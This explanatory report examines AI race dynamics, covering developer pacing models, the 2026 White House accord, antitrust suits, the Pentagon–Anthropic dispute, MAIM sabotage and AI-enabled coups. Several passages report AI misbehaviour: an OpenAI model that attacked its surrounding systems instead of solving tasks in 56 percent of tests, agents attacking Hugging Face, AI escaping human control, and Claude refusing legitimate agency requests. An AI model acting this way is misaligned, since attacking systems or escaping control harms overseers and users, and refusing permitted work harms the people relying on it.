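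OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its actions in August and September support that, though Robinson's complaint was about how the company works between such emergencies.

The two accounts have different implications for policy. If Coxon is right, a common rule that removed the fear of losing would let developers be more careful. If Robinson is right, an overconfident company might remain careless even without competitors, and merging rivals into a single project could put equally overconfident people in charge of the only project. Both could be right, since a crowded race may favour the most confident people. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of employees, because those who stay may be more satisfied with their company's precautions or have more money at stake.

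### Different levels of safety under the same competition

In the simulated race, models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe, even within one company. OpenAI's two models were 37 percentage points apart, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was only 16 points from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If competition largely determined how much risk AI systems took, models from companies competing with each other should have behaved alike.

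Developers' choices about how to build and train each model probably account for much of this variation, since every model faced the same rules and prizes. But Pham and colleagues caution that a model's choices in the game don't measure how safe it is in general.

OpenAI has also compared a newer model, Astra, with an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own tests. It gave the models extremely hard tasks, along with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI reports that Sol, with its usual protections switched off, attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests and that Astra never did. The company had designed the test around the failure it was trying to fix, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations.

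These results are evidence against the idea that competition forces every company to the same level of safety, but they don't rule out that it makes every company less careful than it would otherwise be. Customers also notice cheating on tasks, so a company's success in reducing it may be weak evidence of its efforts against rarer dangers.

### The missing comparison

No one has observed the same AI developer both with and without rivals. The nearest case is OpenAI around the time of GPT-4, when it had fewer close competitors and spent six months on testing. But Google was already a serious rival then, and the models were far less capable than those of 2026.

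Researchers could fill part of the gap cheaply by repeating the race game with some players who have no opponent, or who receive the same prize whether or not they finish first. Developers could publish how much time, staff and computing power they spend on safety tests for each model, including unreleased ones, so that outsiders could check whether that effort shrinks when a rival catches up and recovers when the rival falls behind. Those records would cover only developers that still had competitors, and a developer that had outrun all its rivals might behave differently from one that was merely ahead.

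## How rivals might slow down together

Developers could escape the pressure to rush, without merging, if each had good reason to expect the others to slow down too. Economists have recently worked out when that expectation would be reasonable. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American developers said they wanted to try slowing down together, but the White House, China and antitrust lawyers quickly opposed the idea.

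### Racing ahead of safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can set its speed anywhere from 0 (paused) to 1 and change it at any time, whereas in their earlier model companies could only stop for good.

Meanwhile a safety threshold, the highest level of capability people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. A pause doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up with the systems that already exist.

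Developing at full speed makes a company's own profits grow at rate α and reduces its rival's profits at rate β, which is smaller than α. What the companies do depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

If both companies slow to the threshold speed, each gives up some growth but avoids some of the damage its rival would have done. The lower cutoff is each company's net loss. A company that slows down alone gives up the same growth but avoids none of that damage, so its loss is the higher cutoff.

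Suppose full speed adds 20 percent a year to a company's profits and takes 10 percent from its rival's, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year:

- Below 5 percent, the companies can't sustain pacing, because even a joint slowdown costs each of them more than it saves.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are stable. Each company does best by matching what it expects the other to do.
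- Above 10 percent, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, both companies would earn more if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 1.5 percent less than if it had raced, but that is enough to deter it from slowing down. An agreement can hold in this range if both companies threaten to race forever once either breaks it.

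Even the lowest range is dangerous for everyone else. A hazard of 4 percent a year adds up to a 33 percent chance of disaster over ten years, yet the companies in this example would race. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the harm to society.

Faster progress in safety helps too. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 1 and 2 percent, because companies would give up little by staying at the threshold.

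In the pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead. The company behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader eventually waits for it. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it may prefer to keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and waiting would be dangerous. An agreement therefore becomes harder to reach the longer companies put it off.

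The model also assumes that everyone can tell where the threshold is. But developers disagree about how much danger their systems pose, so a pace that one company considers reasonable could look like cheating to another.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Companies can respond to a rival's speed only if they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between when a company builds a model and when it releases it. During the delay, only that company knows how capable the model is.

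A company that secretly switches to full speed can gain a lead before its rival notices. If the rival takes six months to notice, and developing safely is half as fast as full speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but no faster than the cheater, so it never catches up.

In the example above, with a hazard of 6 percent a year and profits discounted at 20 percent a year, the formulas imply that pacing can survive a delay of up to about 17 months. If the hazard is 5.5 percent, the limit falls to about 8 months. Below 5 percent, pacing fails however short the delay is, and at 10 percent or more it can survive any delay.

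Companies could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could reveal it. The evaluators would have to tell rivals how capable the hidden models were without revealing how the company built them. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how hard it is to separate the two.

### Two countries and a moratorium

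*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, pausing is completely safe, while racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be greater than 1.

The outcome also depends on how far one state is ahead, how much of the prize the winner takes, and how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

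| Situation | What the states do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both fear a catastrophe more than they value winning |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake it |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival winning outweighs fear of catastrophe, especially when the states are level |

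In a simplified case, two equally capable states compete, and winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Racing against a paused rival carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, valued at −C, and otherwise guarantees a win. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so the pause is stable only if C is more than about 2.3. If the loser would still get 0.3, C only has to exceed about 1.3. Making defeat less bad can therefore help sustain a pause.

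If the rival is already racing, pausing only lets it win. Racing and pausing then carry the same 15 percent risk, so C doesn't affect the decision, as in Tan's model. Even states that greatly fear a catastrophe can stay stuck in a race if they don't trust each other.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite open letters and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what national leaders believe, which opinion polls measure only indirectly. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

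### What one developer can achieve alone

Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing developers cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research to the level a common rule would set. The other two cut their share only from 50 to 35 percent, because they are still racing each other. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve by lowering the chance to 6 percent.

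Milder restraint by one developer does little better relative to a shared limit. A developer that cuts its share to 10 percent achieves 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. Rivals might even speed up in response to a small cut. With three developers, this happens if the prize for winning is less than three times what each developer would have at the end of the race whether or not it won.

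A voluntary promise to follow the common pace would not last in Gan's model either, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because the companies in their model can punish a rival that cheats, whereas Gan's developers choose one pace for the whole period and have no chance to respond.

### The proposal of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing AI. It referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

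In a plan published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

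Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
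3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify that everyone complies.

Outside evaluators could provide the visibility that Fudenberg and Koh's model requires, but only limits on the rate of progress would be a common rule. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose that companies stop training models.

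Altman agreed that developers needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers need to go faster, dismissed the risks as overblown.

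President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. He said "guardrails" were possible but "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He later called the danger a hoax. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he saw a large prize for winning and little harm from losing control, the combination that leads to Preemption. Some members of Congress from both parties wanted new rules, but The Straits Times thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

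David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that companies worried about their models could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that it was in their own interest because they could face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. OpenAI's pause in the summer supports his claim that a company can act alone, but Gan's results suggest that doing so would remove only part of the danger. Liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

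### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

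The companies agreed to four layers of safety checks. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of fixing problems. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe one method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

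The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the risk in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Developers would meanwhile raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would cut the risk to about 4 percent.

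Audits could also make pacing easier if they let rivals see each other's hidden models. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so it does little to provide that visibility.

### China's response and the Trump–Xi talks

If only American developers slowed down, Chinese ones could overtake them. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers are four months behind, and even a 12-month delay would last about three times that long. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown by the US alone than against a short one or one that China joined.

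Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and Tom's Hardware reported that his essay also said he wanted to slow China's progress. These aims make the plan easier to defend in Washington but give Chinese developers little reason to join. A follower that had to slow down and stay behind would get worse terms than the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, which catches up.

The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that President Xi Jinping instead called for open-source AI and a global pact on governing it at a summit in New Delhi. China's interest in cooperation may be genuine, but openness also benefits its companies, which are trying to catch up.

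The two governments have nevertheless started talking. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

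US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. A working channel for incidents could still help, because each side would learn more about the dangers the other was seeing.

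### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

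Officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under the previous administration, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. A legal analysis published by Mondaq collects these replies.

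On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege in *Buist v. Anthropic* that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, making the subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the agreement.

The plaintiffs base their case on the companies' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They accept that AI may need to slow down, but call the plan a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own responsibility with collective restraint.

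The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies agreed to something specific and that it harmed customers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but competitors can discuss safety without agreeing on a pace. METR's finding in October that Anthropic had sped up also makes it harder to argue that a slowdown had already harmed subscribers much.

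The charge that coordination protects incumbents is harder to dismiss. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use rules to hold back newer ones. Leading developers could do this by freezing everyone's position, or by setting safety requirements that only they could afford. But a limit that applied only to the most capable systems would let smaller companies catch up. Critics can therefore judge whether a leading developer is serious about pacing or acting as part of a cartel by whether it accepts losing some of its advantage.

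### When a safety agreement becomes a cartel

Existing law offers some precedent for cooperation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns. Frontier developers could similarly share incident reports, model weaknesses and defenses against attacks. According to Mondaq's analysis, discussions of release dates, training budgets, capabilities or the pace of development come much closer to illegal coordination.

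An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if they intend it to protect the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among AI developers simply to release fewer or weaker models could face the same objection.

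Developers would face less legal risk if an independent body published a safety test and each company decided separately what to do with the results. They could reduce the risk further by letting any company take part and by keeping prices, customers and product plans out of their discussions. Courts would still look at the details, and a company might reasonably worry that even a careful arrangement would lead to years of litigation.

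Government guidance would reduce that worry but not remove it. The Justice Department can say which agreements it doesn't intend to challenge, and courts may find its reasoning persuasive. But private plaintiffs can still sue, and only Congress can create a new exemption.

Congress could also set the speed limit, so competitors would not have to agree on one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies asking for regulation. The White House accord says that writing its safety checks into law may eventually make sense. Gan points out that this would make the checks compulsory but still let each developer choose its own speed.

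## What one company or one state would do without rivals

Rivals who want to slow down together have to trust each other and stay within antitrust law. A single developer would have neither problem, so some people who fear a race have considered the idea of having only one developer. But that developer would still have reasons to hurry, and fewer outsiders could stop it.

### The case for a single developer

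In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little. They preferred a monopoly run by a responsible developer to a reckless race, because it would give society time to understand AI and regulate it. They also cited the argument that regulators can monitor a few developers more easily than many.

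Monopolies usually sell less than competitive industries and charge more. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that lower sales could be beneficial if wider use of AI harmed people other than its users. But monopoly profits would also pay for chips, researchers and lobbyists, so a sole developer might reach dangerous capabilities sooner and face weaker rules. Vipra and Korinek recommended regulating the leading developers like public utilities while keeping the market open to newcomers.

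A single developer might also be harder to steal from. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail and could use the US government's best protection. Pooling American computing power might also extend the project's lead over China, giving it more time for testing. But thieves would have more reason to attack it, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings to protect.

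Some officials have wanted a national project to win the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recounts that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Such a project would have no domestic rivals, but it would still be racing foreign ones.

### Pressures that don't need a rival

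Even a company with no rivals has a reason to launch early, because its investors want to be paid sooner. Suppose a monopolist has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would destroy the company, and six more months of testing would cut the chance to 6 percent. The testing would raise the company's expected value by 4.4 percent. But if it delays all profits by half a year, and investors discount them at 10 percent a year, the delay would lower that value by 4.7 percent. The owners would do slightly better by launching now, although waiting would make everyone else much safer. At the discount rate in Gan's baseline, about 3 percent a year, the owners would wait.

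Debt makes waiting more expensive. A company that had borrowed $300 billion at 7 percent would owe $10.5 billion in interest over those six months, even if it had nothing new to sell. If it were close to default, its owners might gamble, like the bank in Keeley's theory. By the same theory, a monopolist with little debt and secure profits should be cautious.

A leader without rivals may still hurry out of a desire for fame or power, or a sincere belief that AI will cure diseases. Someone with that belief may see every month of testing as a month of avoidable deaths. Removing competitors also would not correct the overconfidence that David Robinson described at OpenAI.

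Politicians can also impose deadlines. NASA had no competitor in running the space shuttle, but before the Columbia disaster its managers were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. The board that investigated the disaster reported in 2003 that NASA had distributed a screensaver counting down to that date. It concluded that schedule pressure had influenced managers' decisions, including how they treated the foam that kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. A government that had created an AI project to beat China would find it similarly hard to announce a pause. Forethought thinks the United States could face this difficulty even if centralising AI development had given it a larger lead.

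Secrecy would make such mistakes harder to catch. Competing developers have the skills to examine each other's systems and a commercial reason to publicise faults. If there were only one project, it might employ most of the people able to judge its work, and a government could classify their findings. Outside evaluators could do some of the checking, but they would depend on the project for access and have no comparable systems to test against.

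### When one flaw is everywhere

If most hospitals, banks and factories used versions of the same model, they would share its faults. Vipra and Korinek warned that errors in a model can pass into every product built on it, and that an attacker who tampered with its training data could affect all of them. The provider could also cut off businesses that had no alternative.

Suppose every model has a 2 percent chance each year of a serious failure. If all hospitals use one model, the chance that they all fail together is 2 percent. If five models each serve a fifth of the hospitals and fail independently, that chance drops to about three in a billion, but the chance that at least one model fails rises to 9.6 percent. The average number of hospitals affected each year is the same in both cases, but when only one of the five models fails, most hospitals keep working and can take patients from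 the affected ones.

Real models would not fail independently, because their developers use similar data and training methods and sometimes copy each other's outputs. Five suppliers would therefore offer less protection than this calculation suggests. A single supplier could correct a known fault everywhere at once, so variety helps most against faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

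A state can press a developer to allow uses it considers too dangerous. The clearest case began in autumn 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts it in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control.

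The department demanded that Anthropic drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

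Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The next week Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws.

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier with its own red lines could gain a veto. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to cross one of those lines. He also feared that the company could alter or disable Claude during a war. In November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he added that some military suppliers develop weapons and cannot rely on software they are barred from using for that work. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to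 Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful uses of a system that the armed forces depend on.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal about Americans from surveillance. It denied wanting to approve military operations and repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. It also showed that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had such access and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

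The two sides also disputed what Claude and Anthropic had already done. The government pointed out that Claude had refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

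Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. According to the Associated Press (2026), she wrote that officials could stop using Claude if they were worried about the chain of command, but that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic". In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation under the second law while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the department obtained vital AI during a war.

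The final rulings went in opposite directions:

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the risk require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
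| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation |

Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and had given it no proper chance to respond. A day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin cited as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the second law depends on what a supplier does, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as "manipulating" it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms the officials disliked. National Law Review's *D.C.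 Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that a software company might qualify as a risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the California ruling still blocks the wider bans. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

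Competition helped both sides in this dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. Anthropic had enough other customers to survive, and it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. If Anthropic had been the only developer, its refusal would have come much closer to the veto that Hegseth feared, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to take control of the company.

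If the state owned the only project, there would be no supplier to refuse the government's terms or challenge them in court. Objections would have to come from employees, legislators or citizens. State ownership may appeal to people who trust elected officials more than executives, but it would remove one check on a leader who wanted to use AI against the constitution.

### What Chernobyl does and doesn't show

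The Soviet state designed, built, ran and inspected its own nuclear reactors. After reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials mainly blamed the operators, who had broken rules during a safety test. In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised that account in its report INSAG-7, giving much more weight to the reactor's design.

The reactor had two dangerous features. At low power, the reaction sped up as cooling water turned to steam, and the extra heat produced more steam. The control rods also had graphite sections below the parts that slowed the reaction. If operators inserted the rods from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly increased the power there. In some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge.

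Engineers had seen the rod problem at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers told other plants about it and promised changes but did not make them. The operating instructions never included the warning. INSAG-7 describes a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. It also criticises the lack of an effective independent regulator.

In a state AI monopoly, the people responsible for meeting targets could easily also control the safety information, and every copy of a system could have the same flaw, as more than a dozen Soviet reactors did.

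Chernobyl is weak evidence about how the number of AI developers affects safety, because the Soviet Union was competing with the West. Private ownership does not prevent such failures. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, a Japanese company and its regulator put off better protection against a large tsunami. An independent regulator with the power to shut down reactors might have helped in both countries, and a government could set up a similar regulator for a single AI project.

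The comparison with Chernobyl may also make AI look easier to manage than it is. Soviet engineers understood the control rod problem before the accident and modified the remaining reactors afterwards. An AI developer might not know which flaw it was accepting, and might not get a second attempt if a system escaped human control.

### How other states might respond to a bid for monopoly

A country that merged its own AI developers would still have foreign rivals. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. It predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. Those rivals would have reason to fear ending up at the winner's mercy, or dying along with everyone else if the winner lost control of its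 system.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the sabotage to begin with spying and hidden interference in training runs. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to missile strikes. Each state would hold back because it expected others to wreck its project. They call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, whose data centres would be easy to find and hard to defend. To make the standoff more stable, they suggest agreeing on how far each response may go, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

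Critics at RAND, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good model for MAIM. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence about a rival's software, and risk a war with a nuclear power.

Whether a government would sabotage a rival's AI project depends heavily on the chance that sabotage would work. Suppose the government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the project will lead to permanent domination, which it considers as bad as a war, and that sabotage carries a 10 percent chance of starting a war. If sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, it reduces the risk of domination by 15 percentage points, so the government goes ahead. If the project is protected well enough that sabotage has only a 20 percent chance of working,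 the reduction is just 6 points, and the government holds back. Better security could therefore make a bid for monopoly safer to attempt, but a state that expected its rival's defences to improve would have a reason to strike early.

Recursive self-improvement would make the timing harder still, because a decisive advance might happen inside existing data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments could both expect to win a war. Some analysts think espionage would quickly erase any lead, or that countermeasures would protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. But leaders who wrongly feared losing their nuclear deterrent could act rashly in a crisis. The paper also argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is right, an American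 bid for monopoly could provoke the rival effort it was meant to beat.

### One Western project or several

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. The merged project would have no Western competitor and would work more closely with the US government. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have only weaker AI to help them resist an abuse of power. Forethought expects a merger to reduce the risk of losing control of AI only modestly, since China would probably speed up and regulation could restrain the Western projects even if they stayed separate.

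Forethought stresses that this judgement could easily be wrong. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone with a much higher estimate might reasonably accept more concentrated power. The case for a merger would also be stronger if governments could not protect several projects from theft, or if regulation failed to stop Western developers from racing.

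Forethought also argues that a monopoly is not inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and each still cover their training costs. Regulators could also limit a leader's advantage by requiring it to sell rivals older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

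The design of a project may matter more than the number of projects. Forethought suggests that a central project could train and test the basic models, then share them with companies that adapt them and compete for customers. Alternatively, several developers could keep building their own models, but a central body would have to approve each large increase in capability. Both plans need a competent government, and a government too weak to regulate several companies might also fail to control a single project.

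Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that countries share control through a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban all other frontier training runs, which would give the project a temporary monopoly and time to slow down. Other countries would receive part of the profits and access to some models if they did not steal from the project or race against it. This would give them less reason to sabotage it.

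The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, just enough to give the United States a two-thirds majority if all eight voted with it. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

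Those switches would be a stronger check than the votes, but the proposal concedes that the United States might never accept them. It suggests a weaker alternative in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips. Its author has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because AI research may accelerate less than expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. In that case, a monopoly would improve safety much less, but its members would still have to prevent one another from abusing it.

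## How a small group could use AI to seize power

Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people could refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people who might refuse. A very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

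"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, is about AI systems far more capable than any that existed then. These systems would outperform top human experts at weapons research, hacking, persuasion and political strategy, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

### How refusal stops a coup

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law and ordered troops to drag legislators out of parliament. Legislators and citizens barricaded the entrances, and the National Assembly voted against martial law within two and a half hours (Just Security). Martial law lasted six hours (ICONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers also played a crucial part in ending it (The Diplomat, *The Martial Law Crisis*, 2025). If Yoon had sent machines that obeyed only him, the legislators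 might never have been able to vote.

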